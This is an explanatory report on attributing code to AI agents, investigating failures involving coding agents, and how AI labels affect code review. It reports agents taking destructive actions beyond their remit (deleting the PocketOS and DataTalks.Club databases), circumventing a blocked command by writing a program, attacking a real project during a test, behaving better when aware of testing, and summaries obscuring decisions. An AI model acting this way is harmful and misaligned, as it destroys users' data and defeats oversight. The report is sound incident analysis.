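Git AI and Tracybot can count the same code differently. Git AI applies no similarity threshold, so it records any line that a developer edits between agent runs as human-authored. If a developer renames one variable that appears in 30 of an agent's 100 lines, Git AI would probably count 70 AI-written lines and Tracybot 100. A company that switched tools could therefore see its reported share of AI-written code jump without any change in who wrote the code. Git AI also links each line to a whole session, which may cover several unrelated tasks. Its editor view shows a summary, while Tracybot's shows the full prompts and replies.

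Both tools count code as AI-written only if a supported agent has reported it, so they treat code that a developer pastes from a chatbot in a web browser as human-written. A common format would at least help the tools cover more agents. con/serve's *git ai*, a guide to using that tool for research software, mentions a proposed open standard called Agent Trace, whose backers include Cursor, Cognition and Cloudflare.

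*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares published studies that tracked whole commits, files, single lines or pull requests, and concludes that such choices of method determine the findings on how well agents' code lasts. One of these studies found that human developers do about 83% of the maintenance of AI-generated files. A file that an agent created can therefore have mixed authorship within months, and a label added at its creation becomes less accurate as people edit the file.

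### When everyone knows a model wrote the code

Records can be badly incomplete even when no one is trying to hide anything. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents translated a long proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The proof supports MIP\* = RE, a major result in quantum complexity theory. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the finished library and every commit.

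Lu and colleagues then checked the version history for markers of agent authorship. Of the 2,778 commits, 464 (16.7%) came from accounts with an agent's name. Another 324 came from human accounts but had a trailer naming an agent as co-author, which brought the marked total to 788 (28.4%). Anyone relying on these markers would conclude that people wrote the other 1,990 commits, although people wrote none of them.

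Agent commits went unmarked early in the project because agents ran on the researchers' own computers and used the researchers' Git identities. The team set up separate agent accounts and trailers only later, so the unmarked commits are not a random sample of all commits. Someone who compared "human" with "AI" commits in this repository would partly be comparing early work with late work.

The team's usage logs also have gaps. They cover about 30.1 billion tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Around 2% of the tokens have no model name attached, and more than a fifth have no date, which makes them hard to match to particular commits. Because the 28.4% comes from one project, it is weak evidence of how often markers are missing elsewhere. The project is unusual because the researchers knew the right answer and could measure the error.

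### What missing labels do to the risk ratio

Gaps like these distort the risk ratio. In the earlier example, AI wrote 9,000 of a company's 10,000 changes, and those changes caused 85 of its 100 incidents, which gave a true ratio of 0.63.

Now suppose that a third of the AI-written changes have no label, and that these fail as often as the labelled ones. The company's records then contain 6,000 changes labelled as AI-written, with about 57 incidents. The other 4,000 changes appear to be human-written, with about 43 incidents, although AI wrote 3,000 of them. The apparent failure rates are 0.94% and 1.08%, a ratio of about 0.87. AI-written changes were 37% less likely than human-written ones to cause an incident, but in the records they appear only 13% less likely.

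If *r* is the true ratio and *u* is the share of the supposedly human group that AI really wrote, then:

**apparent ratio = *r* / (1 − *u* + *u* × *r*)**

Here *u* is 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the human group is mislabelled. Missing labels of this kind always pull the ratio towards 1, so they can hide either a higher or a lower risk from AI-written changes. If AI-written changes were twice as risky as human-written ones, the apparent ratio would be only 1.14. It cannot exceed 1.33, however risky AI-written changes are.

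A different error can reverse the conclusion. After an outage, investigators may question the developer and establish that a model wrote the faulty change, while nobody checks the thousands of changes that worked. The company would then count all 85 AI-related incidents against only 6,000 labelled changes, and 15 incidents against 4,000 supposedly human ones. AI-written code would appear to have about 3.8 times the incident rate of human code, even though it was safer than average. A company can avoid this by using the same records for both counts, or by investigating the origin of a random sample of ordinary changes as carefully as it does for the failures.

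### Detecting AI-written code without labels

If models write in a recognisable way, software might be able to restore the missing labels. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) tested part of this idea in January on 33,580 pull requests from five agents. A classifier used 41 features, such as the length of commit messages and the density of comments in the code, to identify which agent submitted each pull request. It reached an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's answers that are right, with recall, the share of an agent's pull requests that it finds.

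Every pull request behind that figure came from an agent, so the test didn't measure whether the classifier can tell an agent from a person. The figure is also an average that gives most weight to Codex, which supplied 65% of the pull requests. Recall for Claude Code, with 458 examples, was only 57%, and the unweighted average of the five agents' scores is about 89%.

Ghaleb's follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), added 6,618 pull requests labeled "human" and could distinguish them from the agents' work. It also confirmed that agents differ mainly in how they describe their changes, and that the code itself does little to tell them apart. However, Horikawa and colleagues report that 5% of the "human" examples contained explicit traces of an agent.

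Horikawa and colleagues ran a harder and more realistic test in October. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established open-source projects, removed the agents' signatures and tested whether several detectors could identify the agents' commits in projects new to the detectors. The best detector scored a random agent commit higher than a random human one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, with no special training for the task, performed about as well as the simpler classifiers.

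The best detector is less useful in practice than it sounds because most of its flags would be wrong. Agents wrote 5.9% of the commits in the test, or 59 in every 1,000. The detector would flag about 88 of those 1,000, but agents would have written only 29 of them, a precision of 33%. A manager who acted on every flag would wrongly accuse about two developers for each correct identification. The detector would also miss the other 30 agent commits.

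If AI wrote 90% of a company's commits and the detector kept the same error rates, almost 99% of the commits it flagged would be AI-written, but so would about 83% of the commits it labeled human. The flags would add little to what the company already knew, and the unflagged commits would be useless as a sample of human work.

Detectors identified agents' commits mostly by their long messages and large changes. In a typical project, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, one detector's score for Claude Code fell from 86% to 60%. A developer could therefore avoid much of the detection by asking the agent for shorter messages. Detectors also did poorly on agents missing from their training data. One detector's score for Copilot fell from 83% in July 2025 to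 61% in May 2026, then rose to 78% by August. The temporary drop may have occurred because Copilot's standard message templates became rarer for a time.

Horikawa and colleagues tested commits that had originally carried a signature, which the researchers hid. Developers who deliberately conceal their use of AI may work differently, and a better detector would not remove this limit. In one dispute the researchers describe, the maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a change of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits had no signature, and the public record doesn't show who was right. Detection can help someone decide which commits to look at first, but it can't replace a record made when the code was written.

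### Session logs and their summaries

Nuclear engineering has stricter rules about such records than most fields. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) tried coding agents at Idaho National Laboratory on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through fusion plant materials. TMAP8 follows a nuclear quality standard that requires changes to be traceable and checked by someone other than the author.

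The team required each commit to state how much AI was involved and to link to an issue explaining its purpose. They also kept the complete machine-readable log of every session, along with a summary that was easier for people to read. The agents wrote these summaries, and Bhave and colleagues found that the summaries shortened or obscured the agents' actual decision process.

In the same project, the researchers asked an agent to read the data points off a published graph. It ignored some points and made others up without expressing any doubt, and the team eventually did the work by hand. An agent's summary is unlikely to mention a mistake the agent hasn't detected, but an investigator with the full log can at least compare what the agent produced with the original graph.

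Bhave and colleagues suggest instructing agents to preserve key prompts and decisions in their summaries, but they also report that agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions. For the full log, they recommend a script that automatically copies it into the repository before each commit, because the script works even if the agent overlooks its instructions. Their findings and recommendations are based on two test cases and their own judgement, and they did not count how many decisions the summaries left out.

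Few people will read full transcripts. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes instead that each commit message include structured trailers listing constraints, rejected options, and what the author did and did not test. A dozen such lines could replace thousands of words of conversation. Trailers that record a gap, such as "Not-tested: customers abroad", would especially help an investigator. But if an agent writes the trailers, they are another AI-written summary with the same risk of omission. Stetsenko outlines a six-month comparison of two teams to test the idea but has no results yet.

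Keeping the model's account of its work separate from what other software recorded lets an investigator check one against the other. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that does this when an agent repairs code after a failed test. The system stores the test's error message without passing it through the model, and keeps the model's explanation in a separate table. In a trial on 30 small programming tasks, about 30% of the pieces of code had such a repair history. The rest dated from the first draft, before any test had failed, so the system has no evidence about why the model wrote them that way.

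### What an investigator would want to find

The table shows a record for the discount check that combines these approaches.

| Item | Entry for the discount check |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Issue 812: refuse expired discount codes at checkout |
| People | Who instructed the agent, who reviewed the change and who merged it |
| Agent | Name and version of the agent and the model, and the permissions they had |
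| Instructions | The developer's exact prompts, and the project's standing instructions on that day |
| Origin of lines | Agent wrote lines 41–60; developer changed the time zone in line 47 before the commit |
| Options discussed | Customer's time zone or server's; developer chose the server's because it was simpler |
| Tests | Results copied directly from the test software; no test with a customer abroad |
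| Known gaps | No record of code pasted from outside the editor |
| Transcript | Location of the full log, who may read it and when the company will delete it |

With this record, an investigator could see within minutes that the developer chose the server's time zone and that nobody tested the consequences. If the commit had only a co-author trailer, the postmortem might have blamed the model. Nobody can replay the session exactly from the record, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

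Storage is manageable for small projects. TraceCoder's records typically took up 52 to 68 kilobytes per task, and the largest took up 480 kilobytes. Its tasks were short exercises, though, and sessions that last for days produce far more text. Bhave and colleagues found that raw logs accumulate quickly, and suggest keeping recent ones in full while compressing or simplifying older ones. This saves space, but simplifying logs can remove details needed to investigate failures that are noticed late. Microsoft's July defect did no visible harm for more than three months, so a company that had simplified its logs after two months would have lost those details. Lossless compression avoids this problem but saves less space.

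Privacy is harder to deal with, because a transcript can contain passwords, customer data and a developer's half-formed or embarrassing questions. Some respondents to Albu and colleagues' survey warned that companies could use such records to monitor staff. The concern is reasonable, since Git AI already offers team leaders dashboards of AI use. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript. That protects developers, but an investigator then needs the developer's cooperation and may lose access when the developer leaves. Developers who expect their managers to read everything may move their questions to a private chatbot, where neither Tracybot nor Git AI would record them. A company could instead open a transcript only when code from that session is part of an incident, keep a list of who read it, and bar its use in performance reviews.

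## Investigating a failure when the author is a model

Someone investigating the online shop's rejected discounts has to find the change that introduced the fault, work out what the author intended, explain the mistake and choose corrective actions. Finding the change works much as it did when people wrote all the code. The other steps used to rely on questioning the author, and a model's answers are a different kind of evidence from an engineer's.

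### Tracing a fault to a commit

Investigators usually begin by running git blame on the faulty lines. Researchers who trace thousands of bugs often use the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It runs git blame on the lines that a bug-fixing commit changed or removed, as they stood just before the fix, and treats the commits it finds as the ones that introduced the bug.

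The last change to a line may not be the one that made it faulty. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, notes that SZZ can wrongly pick a commit that only reformatted the code or one that mixed unrelated changes. If an agent re-indented the shop's checkout file last week, git blame would by default name that commit for every re-indented line of the discount check. SZZ also can't trace a fix that only adds lines, such as a forgotten check. A comparison in server time may have been correct until the shop began selling abroad, in which case a business decision caused the fault rather than a commit.

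Moved code causes a similar problem. Bruce Schneier's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) describes a failure at the software company sketch.dev, where a model changed a "break" to a "continue" while moving a block of code from one file to another. "Break" leaves a loop and "continue" starts its next round, so an error-logging step became an infinite loop and crashed the system. Git blame would correctly attribute that fault to the move. By default, it would also attribute every other line in the block to the move, including any mistake a person had made years earlier. A company that relies on git blame to classify its incidents could therefore count old human faults against its agents, which would inflate *f* in the risk ratio.

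Leith, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, built a tool to trace code that moves between files. Git recognises a renamed file by its overall similarity to the old one, so it can't trace the code when someone splits part of a large file into a new one. Leith's tool searches the old file for the same text. If the text is too common to identify, the tool searches for the function that contained it, and it reports a failure if several functions share that name. Adding the function search cut the share of untraceable blocks from 11.4% to below 2%.

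### Errors that never reach the commit history

Even perfect tracing covers only what someone committed. Leith studied Extractor, a 21,000-line tool that recovers data formats from Apple's compiled programs. Claude models wrote all of its code, tests and commits over several weeks in response to 678 instructions. The session transcripts also recorded the test runs, including those that failed before a commit.

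Leith searched the transcripts for a failed test run followed by an edit and then a successful run of overlapping tests. This pattern doesn't always indicate an error, because the agent sometimes broke the code on purpose to check that a test would fail. A model classified each episode as a defect or a deliberate break. A person then checked every episode labeled a defect and found two mistakes.

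The agent generated code 105 times. In 15 of these cases (14.3%), it introduced an error that the tests caught before any commit. Eight of these errors were in the tests, and three came from not updating tests after a correct change. The other four (3.8% of the 105) were in the tool's own code. With so few cases, the underlying rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 9%. The count excludes errors that the tests missed. There is no human figure for comparison, because mistakes that engineers fix before committing aren't recorded.

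Investigators can learn from mistakes that an agent corrected before committing its code. If an agent had twice used the wrong time zone and fixed the mistake after a failed test, the transcripts would show a recurring weakness, while the commit history would contain only the two corrected changes. The transcripts would also show whether the agent made a failing test pass by repairing the code or by weakening the test.

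### Recovering what the change was for

The traditional next step is to ask the author. In Maestro's podcast episode *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache points out that the person listed in git blame may not know the code because they asked an AI assistant to write it.

The investigator then has to work from the instructions. Leith used the transcripts to find the command that created each Extractor commit, and read the preceding conversation and any to-do lists cited in the commit message. This takes interpretation even when the transcript survives, and some of Leith's transcripts did not survive. Nearly half of the instructions (46%) bundled two or more requests, and 14 of the 210 commits combined several changes.

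The person who gave the instructions can still say what they wanted and what they checked. But their understanding of the code may come from the agent. In the Extractor project, about a quarter of the requests were for the agent to explain something about the project. If an explanation was wrong, the person might unknowingly repeat the error to an investigator.

### How often a model's diagnosis is right

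Leith also measured how often the agent's explanations were wrong. The study broke the agent's responses into single statements and checked about 3,900 of them against the code, the transcripts and later commits. Models from two competing companies scored the statements separately, and a person who checked 400 of the verdicts mostly agreed with them.

One model scored the agent as correct in 94.3% of its statements of fact, 91.1% of its explanations of how existing code worked, and 89.3% of its root-cause diagnoses. Its proposed design fixes scored lowest, at 79.4%, but that figure counts as failures 107 proposals that the user declined. A user might decline a sound proposal because it costs too much. Without the declined proposals, the figure is 93.4%, so most of the apparent weakness in proposing fixes comes from counting them as failures.

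In one of the wrong diagnoses, the user couldn't find a file, and the agent explained that it was in the agent's own working environment, which the user couldn't access. The agent then ran the same command in that environment and got the same error. Next it suggested that something had deleted the file during a long wait. In fact the file had never existed, because an unrelated fault had made every attempt to create it fail silently. Both explanations sounded reasonable, but the agent hadn't checked either one before giving it.

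A postmortem usually contains several causal claims, and each one adds a chance of error. If a model's draft makes five claims, each with an 89.3% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 57% (0.893⁵). If errors tend to cluster in the same drafts, more drafts will be entirely correct.

Testing a claim can take little work. When the agent suggested that raising a limit in Extractor would recover missing values, the user asked for a trial before deciding. The agent tried three settings on 752 lists of values, and none recovered any more values. The fault was elsewhere, and the agent found and fixed it the same day.

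### Whether an agent's account of its own conduct is evidence

An agent's explanation of why it did something is harder to check than a diagnosis of the code, which anyone with the code can verify. A widely read account of an incident in April 2026 illustrates this.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

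The agent deleted the volume using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also permitted deletions. Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the live data, so one request deleted both within nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Railway and Crane later said they had recovered the data, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

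Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, among other failings, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing".

Some claims in the reply are about events, for example that nobody had asked for a deletion and that the agent hadn't read Railway's documentation. An investigator can check these against the log of the agent's tool calls, which is better evidence than the reply. The investigator can also check the rule that the agent quoted, which forbids destructive *git* commands. Deleting a volume through a hosting provider is not a git command, so the agent arguably broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. An investigator who accepted the whole confession would miss this gap in the instructions.

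Other parts of the agent's reply give reasons, such as its guess that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An investigator can confirm from the log that the agent made this guess only if it wrote the guess down before acting. The agent wrote the reply afterwards, when the outcome and the rules were already in the conversation, so another model that had deleted nothing could probably have written much the same confession from the same conversation.

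*LLM Self-Debugging* (tianpan.co engineering blog, 2026) argues that a model's explanations of its own output reflect what a model would typically do, as learned in training, and not the process that produced that output. It excepts summaries of long logs, because the model is then reading evidence rather than examining itself. An agent can therefore be useful for drafting a timeline even if its explanations of its own behaviour are weak evidence.

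Training may make self-reports more reliable. OpenAI has trained models to produce a separate "confession" about how well they complied with their instructions. It found that these confessions are very likely to be accurate, and that most of the errors came from honest confusion. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, so the model gains nothing by using it to make its main answer look better. Crane got an ordinary chat reply, which offers no such assurance. Even a trained confession mainly covers whether the model followed its instructions, while a postmortem also has to establish why it didn't.

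The right response to a failure depends on why the model caused it. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that puts a bug into the software that monitors it. This looks like sabotage, but the agent could also be confused or have made a mistake. Asking the agent is a poor way to find out which, because a saboteur and a confused agent might both say it was a mistake.

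### Rerunning the task with one fact altered

An investigator can put a model back in nearly the same situation many times and measure how often it makes the mistake instead of guessing, which isn't possible with a person. Suppose the shop gives its agent the original discount task 50 times, and the agent uses the wrong time zone in 20 of them. The shop then adds a sentence saying that customers live in several countries and runs the task another 50 times. If the errors fall to two, the missing sentence was a contributing factor. If they stay near 20, it wasn't, even if the agent's explanation cites it. Reruns can't show what an engineer would have done.

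The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used this approach after a serious incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it targeted as simulated, which suggested that it attempted the attack because it misunderstood the situation.

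Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by going back to a point just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the people were real, then let the model continue with simulated tools that had no internet access. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

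As the evidence increased, the model more often answered that an attack would harm real people, but it attacked just as often. If AISI had relied on the model's original explanation, the obvious fix would have been to label real people more clearly, but that made no difference in the reruns. The model's direct answers would also have been misleading, because they suggested an understanding that didn't guide its behavior.

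The reasoning that the model wrote before it acted was also of limited use. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm, so many runs had none to examine. When Mythos 5 gave reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, those reasons were often invalid. Investigators should therefore treat such reasoning as a hypothesis to test, even though it can't be hindsight.

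Reruns can also mislead, because a model may detect that its surroundings are simulated and behave better as a result. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the analysis because it detected the simulation too often. The gap they found between answers and conduct also depended on how they worded the question. If a failure doesn't recur in a sample as small as 25 reruns, its true rate could still be as high as about 11%. Reruns also require the saved context, a realistic copy of the company's tools and continued access to the same version of the model.

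### One case in full: the DataTalks.Club data loss

The data loss at DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning, shows how these steps work together. As in the PocketOS case, the failure was a destructive action, not a defect in model-written code. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, described it in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and in his postmortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

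Grigorev managed the site with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on the list.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code on a new laptop to set up a second site. The agent recommended a separate Terraform project, but Grigorev wanted to save money by sharing the existing network. The agent then reported that it needed to create about a hundred items, although he had expected five or six. It began creating them before he could react, because he had switched off its permission requests. Grigorev stopped it and realised that the state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of what already existed.

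Grigorev told the agent to delete only the new items, leave production alone and show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied the real state file from the old computer. The agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing, so Terraform's list now described the live site. The agent then suggested running "destroy" instead of deleting the remaining items one by one, and he agreed.

At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the live site, including its database. The nightly backups disappeared too, because Amazon's cloud service deletes them along with the database. Grigorev upgraded to a more expensive support plan, and Amazon's staff found a copy that customers can't normally see and restored access to it about a day later.

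Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the hundred unwanted items, but it needed several other conditions to destroy the live site. Grigorev's repairs address most of them:

| Contributing factor | Grigorev's repair |
|---|---|
| The state file was on one computer | Keep it in shared cloud storage |
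| The two sites shared one Terraform project | Give the new site its own project |
| One approved command could delete the live database | Turn on deletion protection in Terraform and in Amazon's service |
| The backups disappeared with the database | Copy them every night to independent storage |
| The agent could reach the live system | Partly accepted: a second cloud account seemed too much work for one person |

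Grigorev doesn't blame Claude for running a command that he had approved. But he told Rootly that he wouldn't have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run "destroy" if he had been working by hand. Under the counterfactual test, this makes the agent a contributing factor, regardless of who was responsible. An investigator looking only for the agent's mistakes would overlook that it also gave the advice that would have kept the two sites apart.

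The interview can't settle whether the agent failed to mention unpacking the state file or Grigorev didn't read the warning, but the session transcript would. The interview also can't show how often the agent would still propose "destroy" when the state file plainly lists a live database, but reruns could. If it rarely does, bad luck played a large part, but if it usually does, anyone who works this way is at risk.

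### Choosing corrective actions

A model doesn't normally carry a lesson from one session into the next, so the team has to build it into the agent's instructions, tests or permissions, or change the model.

Adding instructions is the quickest fix, and it can help a great deal. In AISI's reruns, Mythos 5 attacked in every observed sample until the researchers added an explicit prohibition, after which it attacked in 3 of 25. They put the prohibition in the summary of earlier work, and it might have been more effective in the main instructions. Still, a 12% failure rate is far too high when a failure means a deleted database. PocketOS also had written safety rules, and Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

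Tests work better for defects in code. A test with a customer in Lisbon would stop the faulty discount check from returning, whether a person or a model wrote the next version. If the agent also writes the test, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. In Extractor, the tests contained twice as many of the recorded errors as the tool's own code. A person should therefore at least specify the expected result of any test added after an incident. Tests of the code wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS incident, because the agent acted directly on the live system.

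Permissions are the best protection against destructive actions because they work even if nobody learns why the agent acted. They have to restrict what the agent can reach, because blocking particular commands is not enough. Grigorev mentions a social media post about an agent that couldn't run a deletion command, so it wrote a short program to do the same thing. The story is second-hand, but any agent that can write and run programs could get around a blocked command this way. Crane wants tokens limited to one purpose, backups stored elsewhere and confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. These controls take time to set up and can slow routine work, and they wouldn't fix a coding error such as a wrong date comparison.

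Changing the model is the hardest repair to judge. PocketOS already used what Crane called the industry's flagship model, so it couldn't have bought a better one at the time. Newer Claude models did better in AISI's reruns, but Järviniemi and colleagues think one of them, Opus 5.5, may have improved partly because it was more aware of being tested. A new version can also make mistakes that the old one didn't. A team can at least keep the tasks behind its past incidents and rerun them on the new model before switching.

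### When AI runs the incident response

AI is also taking over part of the investigation. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents that handle complex on-call duties (responding when a service fails). Other agents summarise discussions, search logs and propose repairs.

The quality of the advice matters a great deal. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports research in which correct AI diagnoses helped people perform substantially better than they did alone, while wrong ones left them substantially worse off than with no AI at all. If a correct diagnosis saves *G* minutes, a wrong one costs *L* minutes and the model is right with probability *a*, its advice saves time on average when:

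***a* × *G* > (1 − *a*) × *L***

At the 89.3% accuracy that Leith measured, the advice helps on balance unless a wrong diagnosis does more than eight times as much harm as a correct one does good. But outages may be harder to diagnose than problems during development. Conference slides from USENIX cite a test on 335 real failures in which the best agent found the cause in 11.34% of cases and sounded confident whether it was right or wrong. That agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It is still a reason for a team to measure accuracy on its own past incidents before trusting the advice.

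Even accurate advice may do harm in the long term, because engineers learn how a system behaves partly by repairing it. The consultancy Great Circle (2026) argues that someone who was troubleshooting a service last week will notice a discrepancy that others miss, and that engineers lose this advantage when AI tools do the troubleshooting. Their debugging skills also decline with disuse. The incidents that AI can't resolve are likely to be the strangest and most difficult, so engineers would face harder problems with less practice.

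One reply is that people have safely given up such knowledge before. In a talk published by InfoQ, the speaker points out that few programmers still write assembly, the low-level code that compilers now produce for them. But a compiler normally gives the same output for the same input and is rarely wrong, so its users seldom need to inspect the code it produces. AI diagnosis isn't yet that dependable. The speaker also wants teams to keep training junior engineers to supervise automation.

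InfoQ suggests maintaining the skills with simulated incidents and regular drills. The suggestion comes from a discussion hosted by Uptime Labs, which sells incident-response training, but the idea predates these AI tools: Google already has new engineers re-enact past failures. A team could also let engineers diagnose some minor real incidents before they see the AI's answer. This would slow those repairs, but it would give the engineers practice and produce a record of how often they and the AI were right.

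## Whether reviewers judge code differently when told that AI wrote it

Unlike an investigation after a failure, a label saying that AI wrote the code is available while the reviewer can still stop the change. If the label makes reviewers more careful, it might prevent some failures. It might also lead them to reject sound code, or have no effect. Experiments on such labels appear to disagree, largely because the researchers measured different things.

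### Four possible effects of a label

Suppose the reviewer at the online shop opens the faulty discount check and sees that a coding agent wrote it. The label could change any of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Possible effect on the shop's reviewer | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Expects worse code, or thinks less of the developer who submitted it | Ratings, or the share of changes accepted |
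| Time spent | Looks at the code for three minutes instead of two | A clock or an eye tracker |
| Thoroughness | Reads line by line instead of skimming | Eye movements, or the number of comments |
| Defects found | Notices the wrong time zone | The share of known faults reported, or of wrong changes rejected |

Only the last outcome protects customers, and the other three don't guarantee it. A suspicious reviewer could spend the extra minute on variable names and still approve code that uses the wrong time zone. A reviewer who rejects more of everything will stop more faults but also more sound changes, so lower trust isn't an improvement in itself. An experiment needs both correct and incorrect code to distinguish better judgement from general suspicion.

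### Trust in the code and in its author

The oldest evidence predates large language models. In 2020, Huang and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 37 students as they reviewed pull requests supposedly written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted fewer of the pull requests attributed to the machine, although *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as small. The supposed machine was an automated repair tool that worked alone, so the result may not apply to code that a developer wrote with an AI assistant.

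*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of Python code. They were told that another engineer had written it, either with or without AI. Those told that AI had helped rated the author's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

In *fear of judgment deters women from ai tools* (Çıtak, 2025), engineers' average rating of the developer's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale when the code had an AI label. Their average ratings of the code itself, 7.02 and 6.90, did not differ significantly. The label can therefore harm a developer's reputation without making reviewers more suspicious of the code.

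The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. They rated the supposed AI user 0.46 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread), compared with 0.02 among reviewers who had adopted it. The penalty may therefore fade as more people use AI, but the reviewers had chosen whether to adopt it. People who already thought poorly of AI users may have avoided the tool, and making them use it wouldn't necessarily change their opinion.

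*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether engineers at Microsoft judge code more harshly when told that AI helped write it. Of the participants, 97.8% used AI to generate code at least occasionally. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four code snippets, for a total of 1,788 reviews. The researchers randomly varied whether each snippet's commit message said that AI had assisted or that the author had used no AI, and whether the page listed the author as a Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior) engineer.

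The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, the author's competence or the author's laziness. The estimated effect on competence was a fall of 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. The penalty Gai's team found would be a fall of about 0.28 on this scale, well outside the interval.

Engineers did rate the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it, and they rated the author's competence 0.18 standard deviations lower. Senior reviewers were no more prone to this bias than junior ones. A team that hides AI labels to keep reviews fair but displays job titles may therefore be hiding the information that biases reviewers less.

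The comparison between the two labels isn't quite fair, because the author's title stayed at the top of the page with a name and a photo, while the AI sentence sat in the commit message without highlighting. Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each participant noticed it. Some clearly did, since 28 of 238 written comments on reviews with the AI label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the others. But if fewer than about 46% of participants noticed the sentence, those who did could have applied a penalty as large as the earlier one without it showing in the average. The experiment is good evidence that a discreet disclosure does little harm at Microsoft, but weaker evidence about a conspicuous one.

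The Microsoft sentence described an AI-assisted change with a named human author who remained responsible for it. A reviewer who is indifferent to that disclosure might still judge a pull request differently if an agent wrote and submitted it.

Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty for disclosing AI use to persist as AI spreads. In their 13 experiments on other kinds of work, from analytics to creative writing, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less even if AI had only proofread their work. The Microsoft result is a counterexample, but it comes from one workplace, and no one has followed the same reviewers as their own use of AI grew.

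### Time and thoroughness

Reviewers look longer at code when it is labelled as AI-written, at least when the code is fairly complex. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The code came from pre-October 2021 versions of open-source projects, so people had written it. The researchers planted faults in it and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Each passage had the label for some participants but not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the extra viewing time.

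An eye tracker distinguishes fixations, when the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second, from saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. The total duration of the fixations on a passage shows how long someone spent on it. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants normally fixated on one six-line passage for about 15 seconds, and the AI label added about five seconds, or a third. On a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made almost no difference to very short passages. The distance participants' eyes jumped between fixations didn't change, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that they spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. They cite a similar result from a 2020 study in which Bertram and colleagues labelled patches as machine-generated. Reviewers in that study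 shifted their gaze from the code to the tests, but their eyes jumped about as far as before.

This measure of thoroughness is debatable, because a reviewer can read the same lines twice, or think harder about a nested condition, without making shorter jumps. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which people who fixated longer on buggy code also found more bugs. The extra 15 seconds might therefore have been useful, but the researchers chose not to score whether participants found the planted faults, and told them in advance that they wouldn't.

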